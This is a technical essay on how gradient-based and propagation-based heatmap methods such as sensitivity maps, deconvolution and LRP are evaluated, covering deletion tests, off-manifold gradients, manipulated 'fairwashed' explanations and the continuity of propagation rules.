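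Researchers still use the test. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) adapted it for transformers that classify EEG recordings of brain activity and reported an AOPC of 0.804 for LRP and 0.052 for a random order.

### Networks, images and settings

Samek and colleagues used two existing classifiers unchanged. Both have five convolutional and three fully connected layers, with ReLUs, max-pooling and local normalisation in between. One was trained to recognise 205 scene categories from 2,448,873 MIT Places photographs, and the other to recognise objects from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

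The scene classifier received 5,040 images from the MIT Places test set and 5,040 from SUN397. The object classifier received 5,040 images from ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition dataset. Every heatmap explained the class the network predicted, right or wrong, so the test needed no labels.

Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157 percent of the image, and the regions did not overlap. The test stopped after 100 regions, when noise covered 15.7 percent of the image. Samek and colleagues drew the noise from a uniform distribution because they wanted to count a region as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and ran the same procedure on randomly ordered regions as a baseline. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 cores, so the researchers limited the sample to 5,040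 images per dataset.

They combined the colour channels in the same way for the deconvolution and sensitivity maps, which made both unsigned, while the LRP maps kept their signs. They ran LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 100$. They took these settings from Bach and colleagues and did not tune them for the new test.

### Results

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, deconvolution came second and sensitivity maps came last. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ. Deconvolution was well above the random baseline.

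All methods beat the baseline by less on the two scene datasets than on ILSVRC2012. Samek and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, while the background of an object photograph matters less. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) has a small example that shows why this would narrow the gap. It compares two linear models with four input features, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other, so both models output 1 and the weights are perfect attributions. When the features are deleted from largest weight to smallest, the fall from the original output, averaged over the four steps, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. A random order gives an expected 0.625 for both. Perfect attributions therefore beat a random order by 0.125 in the first model, where the evidence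 is spread out, and by 0.275 in the second, where one feature dominates.

On SUN397, however, the curve for sensitivity maps lay below the curve for random rankings, which spread-out evidence cannot explain. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, sensitivity maps were clearly better than random, at least in the early steps.

LRP and deconvolution produced better rankings of SUN397 regions. An earlier experiment also showed that the MIT Places classifier relies on recognisable parts of SUN photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, repeatedly removed the segment that mattered least to the correct class until the classifier made a mistake. The bed remained in 87 percent of the bedroom photographs, and paintings remained in 81 percent of the art gallery photographs.

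The journal version of the study, published in 2017, has an appendix that tests other region sizes, from single pixels to squares of 19 by 19. Samek and colleagues found that LRP-ε gave the best results at every size and that $\varepsilon = 1$ worked better than much larger or smaller values. But deconvolution beat sensitivity maps only with regions of 9 by 9 and 19 by 19. They argue that deconvolution does worse with small regions because it highlights patterns shaped like the network's filters, which are up to 11 pixels wide, and small patches of noise barely disturb a filter's response. Second place in the main experiment therefore depended partly on the region size. To save computing time, they left the random baseline out of the appendix, so the below-chance result on SUN397 was tested with only one region size.

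### The explanation from the data manifold

Samek and colleagues attribute the contrast to derivatives being unreliable off the data manifold. They say the effect is weaker on the MIT Places test images because these are much closer to the training images. The journal version repeats this explanation almost word for word. It also argues that LRP maps change gradually with the input while derivatives can change abruptly, but its additional experiments vary only the region size and the LRP setting.

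Neither version measures how far the images are from the training data, but the two collections are closely related. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, took the categories for MIT Places from SUN and removed images that appeared in both. The classifier's categories also included all those in the test, so this is a mild covariate shift.

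The classifier was also more accurate on the supposedly unfamiliar images. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues report 66.2 percent accuracy on SUN images from the 205 shared categories and 50.0 percent on the MIT Places test set. The correct category was missing from the network's top five predictions for 8.1 percent of the SUN images and 18.9 percent of the MIT Places images. High accuracy doesn't guarantee useful derivatives, because a network can give the correct class the highest score even if that score varies erratically with small changes to the image. Still, these figures make it harder to argue that the network was poorly trained for SUN397.

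If the derivatives were more erratic on SUN397, the maps might also be noisier. Samek and colleagues measured noise by the size of the compressed heatmap files, since random detail compresses badly. Sensitivity maps averaged 183 kilobytes as PNG files and 25 kilobytes as JPEGs on both scene datasets. They also looked close to random to the researchers on both. The file sizes give no sign of extra noise on SUN397, though file size is a crude measure that could miss a change in which regions rank highest.

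Another difficulty is that arbitrary derivatives should produce a ranking about as good as a random one. A result below random suggests that the ranking systematically favors regions that matter less than average. The journal version contains a possible reason, although Samek and colleagues do not connect it with SUN397. In a photograph of a scooter, the derivative can be large on the empty street because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter", but covering the street with noise removes little evidence. This could happen in any photograph with a plain background, including one from the training set.

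The layout of the noise may also matter. A random ranking scatters patches across the picture, while a heatmap may concentrate them in one area and leave other evidence intact. A meaningless heatmap that does this could score below the baseline. Noise patches also take images from both datasets off the manifold. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) notes that such images can change predictions even when pixels are chosen at random.

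### Other possible causes

SUN397 and MIT Places differ in more than their distance from the training images. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of images from SUN, ImageNet and MIT Places and asked which pair looked most alike. Each pair came from a single dataset, and all pairs in a trial showed the same category. The workers chose a SUN pair in 50 percent of trials and an MIT Places pair in 17 percent. SUN photographs are therefore less varied within a category than MIT Places photographs, and the two datasets may also differ in how much plain background their images contain or where the important objects are.

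The methods also differed in how they treated signs. If a region counts strongly against the predicted class, an unsigned map can rank it near the top, and covering it then raises the score. LRP gives the region a negative relevance and ranks it near the bottom. Keeping the sign of the derivative would not be enough to fix the unsigned map. As *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) points out, the derivative of $f(x) = \omega x$ is $\omega$ whatever the sign of $x$, but the sign of the output depends on both $\omega$ and $x$. Gradient × input gives the correct sign in this case.

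Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found a large advantage for signed methods in a similar test on CIFAR-10 that replaced single pixels instead of regions. Gradient × input came first when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour. When they used random colours, SHAP came first, a signed method they computed with a variant of DeepLIFT. They also tested deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive relevance. It did no better than sensitivity maps when they used the average colour, and worse when they used random colours, which are closer to the noise in the 2015 experiment. On these familiar images, whether a method kept the sign predicted its rank better than whether it was pointwise.

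Sensitivity maps were unsigned on both SUN397 and MIT Places, so the missing signs alone cannot explain why these maps did worse on SUN397. Deconvolution maps were also unsigned, and they beat the baseline on SUN397. But losing the sign could hurt the maps more on one dataset than on another, for example if its images contain more evidence against the predicted class. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that the usefulness of taking absolute derivatives depends on the dataset. On ImageNet it made the maps clearer, perhaps because an object can be darker or lighter than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive derivative is a meaningful signal for the class.

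Comparisons among LRP rules also raise doubts about whether moving away from the derivative is what helps. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) ran a similar deletion test with five LRP settings on 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places. When they used a Taylor expansion for the normalisation layers, the ranking from best to worst was the same on both datasets: LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 1$, then 0.01, then 100, then LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and then the z+ rule. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps LRP close to LRP-0, and so to gradient × input if the rule also includes the biases. The z+ rule, which came last, is much further from the derivative.

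This order partly changed when Binder and colleagues simply passed relevance through the normalisation layers. Setting $\varepsilon = 100$ then did better than $\varepsilon = 0.01$, as it had by a wide margin in the 2015 experiment. They did not test SUN397, so the z+ rule could still have an advantage on less familiar images.

Finally, the contrast comes from one trained network and from averages over thousands of images. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently their four methods ranked from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With random colours and 100 replaced pixels, alpha was 0.13, far below the 0.65 that they give as a usual threshold for reliability. Sensitivity maps could therefore have done better than chance on many SUN397 images even though their average was below the baseline.

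### Experiments that would separate the causes

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the images, researchers could train two networks with the same architecture, one on MIT Places and one on SUN397, and test each on new images from both datasets. The training sets would have to be the same size, which would be difficult because some of the shared categories have only about 50 images in SUN. If distance from the training data is the cause, each network's sensitivity maps should do worse on the other network's dataset. If the content of the SUN397 images is the cause, both networks' maps should do worse on SUN397.

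| Possible cause | Control experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Crossed training on both datasets | Each network does worse on the other dataset |
| Content of the images | Crossed training on both datasets | Both networks do worse on SUN397 |
| Missing signs | Gradient × input on SUN397, and LRP with absolute values | Gradient × input beats the baseline, and LRP loses much of its lead |
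| Layout of the noise | Heatmaps from other images as the baseline | Sensitivity maps are no longer below the baseline |
| Peculiarities of one network | Several networks with different random starting weights | Only some networks show the contrast |

Even without a new network, one could measure how far each test image is from its nearest training images, for instance by comparing activations in a late layer. If Samek and colleagues are right, the MIT Places images farthest from the training data should have poor sensitivity maps, and the SUN397 images closest to it should have good ones. Comparing images with similar scores and amounts of clutter would keep differences in either from distorting the result.

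Gradient × input would most directly test whether sensitivity maps do poorly because they take the derivative at a single point. It uses the same derivatives, so if training has left them meaningless on SUN397, it should fail there too. If it performed as well as LRP, the sensitivity maps' poor result would be due more to discarding signs and pixel values than to using a single point.

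## Theory: what a gradient shows where training data are absent

Samek and colleagues attributed the poor sensitivity maps on SUN397 to derivatives that are unreliable off the data manifold. Part of this explanation has a firm mathematical basis. Training fits a network's outputs at the training inputs, so it constrains the slope only in directions in which those inputs differ from one another. In any other direction, the slope can take almost any value without raising the training error, because it does not affect the output on any training input.

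### Directions that training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show this for a network with one hidden layer, $N(x) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x)$, whose training inputs all lie in a flat subspace $P$. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and leaves the output weights $u_i$ alone. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, loss $L$ and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes $w_i$ by

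$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, L'\big(y N(x)\big)\, y\, u_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top x > 0]\; x$$

Everything in front of the final $x$ is a single number, so the change is a multiple of $x$ and lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. The network's gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, so it includes this random part.

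Suppose $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are active and $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions are perpendicular to $P$. With standard starting weights, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell / 2md}$ with high probability. This bound is 0.47 if half the neurons are active and 90 percent of the directions are perpendicular. Under further conditions, a perturbation in these directions that is much shorter than the input flips the predicted class.

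Photographs lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions capture 95 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. Their proof covers only two-layer networks, but they saw similar behaviour in experiments with deeper ones.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on a very simple task, reproducing linear functions. The networks extrapolated well if the training data covered all directions, but made much larger errors if one feature had the same value in every example.

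### Any heatmap can fit the same data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the data lie on a smooth manifold $S$ with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$ dimensions. Take any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives and any target heatmap $h^t$. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives the same output as $g$ everywhere on $S$, but whose gradient is close to the target at every point of $S$:

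$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( \frac{\partial \tilde g}{\partial x_i}(x) - h^t_i(x) \right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

This assumes that both maps are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. If the manifold has 100 dimensions and the images have 3,072 values, the mean squared error is at most 0.033. The two classifiers have the same training and test error, so testing on real data cannot distinguish them.

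The proof uses two sets of local coordinates. The $d$ coordinates in $s$ give the position along the manifold, and the other $D - d$ coordinates, $t_1, t_2, \dots$, give the offset from it and are zero on it. If $f$ is the original function on the manifold, one can extend it to the surrounding space by

$$F(s, t) = f(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{D-d} t_k\, v_k(s)$$

The added terms vanish on the manifold, so $F$ equals $f$ there. But the derivative of $F$ with respect to $t_k$ is $v_k$, which one can choose freely. Setting every $v_k$ to the target value leaves errors only in the $d$ directions along the manifold. Each squared error is at most 1, which gives the bound $d/D$. A curved manifold needs several such coordinate systems, which the proof blends using weights that add up to one.

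Anders and colleagues extend the theorem to gradient × input and to LRP-ε. The LRP-ε extension relies on the equality between LRP and gradient × input in ReLU networks, so strictly it applies only to LRP-0 or to LRP-ε with a negligible $\varepsilon$. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

### A bank that hides discrimination

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that decides on loans by logistic regression. The features are gender, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income on a scale from 0 to 1. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient is (0.9, 0.1) and correctly shows that the score depends mostly on gender. The bank then adds a third feature, the taxes each applicant has paid. Everyone pays 40 percent of their income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank adds 1,000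 times this expression to the score. No decision changes, but the gradient goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible next to income and taxes.

For example, a woman has an income of 0.5 and has paid taxes of 0.2. Both classifiers give her a score of −0.85, which the logistic function converts to a 30 percent probability of a loan. A second woman has the same income but paid only 0.19 because of a tax credit. Her income and taxes break a relation that held for everyone in the training data.

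| | Taxes of 0.20 | Taxes of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original classifier | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Score from the altered classifier | −0.85 | 9.15 |
| Loan probability, original | 30% | 30% |
| Loan probability, altered | 30% | over 99.9% |

The second woman's taxes are lower by 0.01 and her score is higher by 10, which matches the slope of −1000. The gradient correctly describes the altered classifier, but the classifier's behaviour here is arbitrary because no training example constrained it.

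Whether the gradient is also faithful for the first woman depends on which changes we allow. If her income rises by 0.01 and her taxes stay the same, her score rises by 4.001, as the gradient predicts. If her taxes rise with her income, as they would for any real applicant, her score rises by only 0.001. The gradient correctly describes how the classifier responds to changes in single features, but it is misleading about which features separate accepted applicants from rejected ones.

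The example also shows that the explanation of the 2015 result is incomplete. If a score is linear, its signed gradient predicts the effect of every deletion exactly, however arbitrary the slopes are. Untrained slopes alone therefore don't make a gradient fail a deletion test. For it to fail, either the slopes must change between the original and altered images, or the map must discard information the test depends on, as sensitivity maps do when they drop the sign.

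### Planted heatmaps in image classifiers, including LRP

To test the theorem on images, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. One term of the training loss kept the outputs close to those of the original network, and the other pulled the heatmap of every image towards a picture of the number 42. On unseen test images, the similarity between heatmap and target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points overall, although on CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

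The manipulation worked for LRP too. In these experiments LRP used the z+ rule in every layer except the first, so it was a whole-network propagation method, not equivalent to gradient × input. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, planting the number in the LRP maps reduced accuracy less than planting it in the maps of any gradient-based method. This is evidence that the problem affects LRP as well. The researchers planted the number on purpose, so the result doesn't show how far LRP maps drift in ordinary training, but it does show that correct outputs on the data don't determine a network's LRP maps.

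Unlike the gradient, the z+ rule can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. For example, we can add two neurons to the earlier two-input network, $f = 2h_1 + h_2$, both equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with output weights of 100 and −100. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the function and its gradient stay the same everywhere. But the z+ rule counts only positive contributions, so almost all the relevance flows through the neuron with the weight of 100. At the input (1, 1.9), the attribution changes from (1.2, 1.9) to (0.02, 3.08).

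Adding the same amount to all class scores does not change the softmax output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can therefore add an arbitrary function $q(x)$ to every score without changing the class probabilities or the training loss for any input. The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of $q$. Unlike the slopes in the theorem, this change can also affect directions along the manifold. The gradient of the difference between two class scores does not change, because $q$ cancels.

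*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in VGG-19. After the alteration, heatmaps for the pre-softmax scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change. The paper gives the same warning about LRP and DeepLIFT.

### How much of an ordinary gradient points off the manifold

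Most networks have not been manipulated to produce a chosen heatmap, so the theorem matters in practice only if ordinary training also leaves large slopes in directions that leave the manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured this on images of digits that they produced with a generative model. The model turned ten numbers into an image of 1,024 pixels, so they knew the ten-dimensional manifold exactly. At each image they computed the tangent space, the set of directions in which a small step stays on the manifold. They then projected the gradient onto this space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole gradient.

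A random vector would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The gradient of a network with over 99 percent accuracy scored 0.31 on average, so only about a tenth of its squared length lay along the manifold. Gradient × input scored 0.40. The gradient's score rose quickly at the start of training, then fell again as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie along the manifold for about half of its inputs and perpendicular to it for the rest.

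In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) made random changes to CIFAR-10 images, some along the data manifold and some off it. They estimated the manifold's tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no regularisation, a ResNet-18 reacted more strongly to the changes off the manifold than to those along it.

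All these measurements come from familiar images. If untrained slopes spoil sensitivity maps, they should do so on MIT Places as well as on SUN397, so they don't explain why the maps did worse on SUN397. Something else would also have to get worse with distance from the training images. It may be the part of the gradient along the manifold of realistic photographs. Training shapes this part near the training images, but farther away it is extrapolated, like the rest of the gradient. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens, so only measurements on out-of-distribution inputs can show it.

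### Projection onto the manifold

Anders and colleagues propose removing the untrained part by projecting each attribution onto the tangent space. In the loan example, the projected gradient is about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both classifiers, so the discrimination becomes visible again. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they estimated the tangent space by fitting a 30-dimensional plane to an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. For CIFAR-10, whose images are too far apart for this method, they trained autoencoders, and the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. The projected maps were also considerably harder to manipulate directly.

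The remedy works only for inputs on the manifold, because an input off the manifold has no tangent space. One could use the tangent space of the nearest realistic input, but the result would leave out how the network responds to the unusual part of the actual input. For the woman with the tax credit, the projected gradient assigns taxes a slope of 0.034, although a difference of 0.01 in taxes raised her score by 10 and decided her application.

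For a SUN397 photograph, the result of projecting the gradient depends on how the manifold is defined. If the manifold includes all realistic photographs, the image has a tangent space, but MIT Places may never have covered some of its directions. Projection would keep the slopes in those directions even though training didn't constrain them. If the manifold includes only images like those in MIT Places, the photograph may have no tangent space.

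Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an attribution unrelated to the structure of the data is no explanation, even if it shows what most affected the network's output. Participants in their user study called the part of the attribution along the data manifold more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons. But the researchers note that even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, so these comparisons measure plausibility. A faithful account of an out-of-distribution input may have to include the unstructured part.

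### Gradients that change too fast

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function plus a constant. The gradient is constant inside a region and can jump at the border, as it did between the two nearby points in the two-input example. If the regions are small, a gradient describes the network only over a tiny distance, and a patch of noise moves the image much farther.

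In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at two inputs. They built networks with random weights and a single number as input, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise.

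The reason lies in the paths that connect the input to the output. A path counts towards the gradient only if every neuron on it is active. Suppose each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and two inputs share a quarter. Then a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths through $L$ layers is active for one input, and $(1/4)^L$ is active for both. The share of one input's active paths that also serve the other is therefore

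$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients equals this number. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, keep more of the correlation. With normalisation it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

For the seven hidden layers of the 2015 classifiers, the formula gives less than 1 percent. This overstates the problem for a trained network, since the analysis covers random weights and pairs of inputs that share few active neurons. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, plausibly mainly near the data. That would produce the deterioration with distance that Samek and colleagues' explanation requires, but the 2017 paper does not test this.

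### Gradients that stop changing

Very far from the data, by contrast, the gradient of a ReLU network stops changing along a ray from the origin. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) consider such a ray through an input $x$. The network has finitely many regions, all convex, so the ray can cross each one only once. Beyond some distance it therefore stays in a single region, where the gradient is constant. The score gaps between classes generally keep growing from there on, so the softmax confidence in one class approaches 100 percent.

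Such a gradient is perfectly stable along the ray and correctly describes the function there, whether or not the function makes sense.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit. But linear behaviour can begin just outside the range of the training data. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions there, and the lines explained more than 99 percent of the variance. Their tasks used low-dimensional functions, not photographs. Smooth activation functions need separate analysis. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. The GELU network in the paper diverged on both sides, even though the function itself flattens on one.

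Networks may behave differently on realistic out-of-distribution images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as noise, sketches in place of photographs, and new subtypes of known classes. The easier it was to tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant. For a classifier, this constant prediction roughly matches the class frequencies in the training set. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

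Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals and the biases largely determined the output. LRP-0 and gradient × input don't assign the biases' contribution to any pixel, so they should account for less of the score on such inputs. A nearly constant output also limits how much the score can change over long distances, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks behave erratically off the manifold. The score can still have steep slopes over short distances.

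### Noise from the starting weights

If untrained slopes keep part of their random starting values, two networks that differ only in those values should give different heatmaps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of the same network from different random starting weights and compared their gradients for the same image. They divided the length of the average gradient by the length of the standard deviation across networks. This signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The standard deviation was thus about twice as large as the average gradient, although the copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette were all between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accurate.

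Random choices during training, such as the order of the images, also cause noise. When Woerl and colleagues gave all copies the same starting weights and varied only these choices, the ratio rose from 0.69 to just 0.83. Wider networks had less noise, while depth, ReLUs and max-pooling increased it. Methods that compare the input with a baseline were noisy too, with ratios of 0.45 to 0.98 for DeepLIFT and 0.58 to 0.74 for integrated gradients. The study did not include LRP.

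Despite this variation, each gradient can still be faithful to its own network. Two networks can agree on the labels but compute different functions, and then their heatmaps should differ. But the variation makes a heatmap from one network weak evidence about which parts of a picture indicate a scene or a disease in general. The test images came from the usual validation sets, so the results don't show whether the noise grows on unfamiliar images.

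### What averaging can repair

If $u$ is the noise that SmoothGrad adds to an input before averaging the gradients, then

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla f(x + u)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x + u)\big]$$

so the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. This repairs abrupt jumps between regions. In the two-input example, the gradient is (5, −1) on one side of the border and (1, 1) on the other, and averaging around a point on the border with small symmetric noise gives (3, 0). The result changes gradually as the input moves, and it describes the network over a distance that the user can choose.

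Averaging can't remove a slope that is the same at all nearby points. The altered loan classifier has the gradient (0.9, 400.1, −1000) everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns exactly that gradient. Some noise from the starting weights also remains after averaging. When Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio was still only 0.47 to 0.88. In tests by Bordt and colleagues, SmoothGrad followed the manifold better than the other methods on handwritten letters and two sets of medical images, but it brought no gain on the small digits.

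Averaging the gradients of separately trained networks directly reduces the random part. This noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, so Woerl and colleagues calculate that 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 5.5 and 50 networks by a factor of 7. Since differentiation is linear, the average gradient is the exact gradient of the networks' average score, which makes it a faithful attribution for a system that averages their scores. It can be a poor one for any single network, because averaging removes that network's peculiarities along with the noise. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks share, such as those that arise when they all extrapolate in the same way across a gap in the training data.

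Only changing the network can reduce the untrained slopes. In the setting that Melamed and colleagues analyse, smaller starting weights shrink these slopes in proportion. A penalty on large weights multiplies the slopes by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, so they fade during long training. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the share of the gradient along the manifold from 0.31 to 0.68 on the digits that Bordt and colleagues generated.

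Srinivas and colleagues found that strengthening the regularisation at first made the network less sensitive off the manifold while its sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. When they strengthened it further, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

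## Theory: why propagation rules can change less

Regularisation makes gradients steadier by changing the network, whereas deconvolution and LRP change only the backward pass. Samek and colleagues argue that this is why the deconvolution and LRP maps held up on SUN397. They cite the rules' lack of multiplication by an on/off mask, normalisation at each layer, and conservation of the total. A rival explanation from later work is that many of these maps hold up because they barely depend on the network's upper layers. Such a map would be stable on unfamiliar images without being faithful.

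### Continuity at the ReLU

The on/off mask at each ReLU can make the gradient jump after a small change in the image. Samek and colleagues expect a map made from such a gradient to show mostly local details. The ReLU steps of deconvolution and LRP do not jump, and they argue that this lets evidence for the whole object appear in the map.

With LRP-0, however, the jump returns at the linear layer, where neuron $j$ multiplies each contribution by $R_j / z_j$. Just above the neuron's threshold, $R_j$ shrinks in proportion to $z_j$, so the ratio stays the same however small $z_j$ becomes, but just below the threshold the neuron is inactive and passes no relevance down. This jump is expected, because LRP-0 equals gradient × input in ReLU networks.

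LRP-ε removes the jump. For the same relevance, an active neuron passes down the LRP-0 amount multiplied by

$$\frac{z_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}$$

which is 0 at the threshold and one half at $z_j = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one of the settings in the 2015 experiment, the factor already reaches 0.91 at $z_j = 0.1$, so the jump becomes a very steep ramp. With $\varepsilon = 100$, another of the settings, it is about 0.01 at $z_j = 1$ and 0.09 at $z_j = 10$. Strongly active neurons then dominate the map, and a neuron near its threshold hardly matters. The z+ rule is continuous for a simpler reason. Its shares never exceed 1, so the amount a neuron passes down shrinks to zero along with its relevance.

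*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that LRP-0 maps jump when a single ReLU switches on or off, while z+ maps do not. In its test on VGG-16, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5 percent and the maps of the other rules by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. The paper also shows that the map from any of the rules can jump when a different neuron becomes the largest in a max-pooling layer. Sensitivity maps and deconvolution maps can jump there too, because both methods treat max-pooling the same way.

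Whether the map jumps at a neuron's threshold also depends on how the rule treats biases. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the formula that Samek and colleagues print, it equals $-b_j$ at the threshold instead of zero. The relevance still shrinks to zero there, so the jump disappears. But a positive bias can keep a neuron active while its inputs cancel exactly. The denominator is then zero, and the map's values can grow without limit near that point.

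Continuity concerns small changes to one image, and a SUN397 photograph is not a slightly altered MIT Places photograph. The gradient's jumps could explain why sensitivity maps did worse on SUN397 only if they were larger or more frequent there. Samek and colleagues did not measure the jumps.

### Normalisation and conservation

Deconvolution multiplies the signal by the weights without rescaling it, so if two neurons receive the same signal but one has incoming weights ten times as large, that neuron passes down ten times as much. Samek and colleagues note that a few dominant signals may therefore determine most of the map. In LRP, the shares a neuron passes down add up to 1, apart from losses to biases and the stabiliser, so large weights alone do not increase the total.

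The shares can still be large if they have different signs. In LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive contributions together receive twice the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones together receive the neuron's relevance with its sign flipped. The sum of absolute relevances can therefore triple at each layer. Over the eight weight layers of the 2015 classifiers, it could reach $3^8 = 6{,}561$ times the score, although much of this cancels where paths meet. The z+ rule prevents this growth because its shares are never negative.

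Conservation matters less for the 2015 result, because LRP-ε did well without it. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the stabiliser absorbs most of the relevance at any neuron whose input is well below 100, yet this setting did much better than $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Multiplying every relevance by a constant could restore the total, but it would leave the ranking, and therefore the AOPC, unchanged.

Nor does conservation make a map meaningful, as Bach and colleagues' counterexample showed. Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules even give relevance to features that have no effect at all. For example, in

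$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

the last two terms always cancel, so $x_2$ never matters. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the z+ rule divides it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Method | Continuous at a ReLU | Normalised at each layer | Adds up to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | No | No | No |
| Deconvolution | Yes | No | No |
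| LRP-0, biases in the denominator | No | Yes | Only without biases |
| LRP-ε, large ε | Yes | Partly | No |
| z+ rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deconvolution beat the random baseline on SUN397 even though it has neither normalisation nor conservation. Of the three properties, only continuity could explain why both deconvolution and LRP held up. But a map that never changes is also continuous, so the rival explanation is still possible.

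### Products of non-negative matrices

The z+ rule can be written as a matrix for each layer. Each column belongs to one neuron in the upper layer and lists the shares of that neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. The map is the product of all these matrices, applied to a vector that contains the score of the chosen class. None of the matrices has a negative entry.
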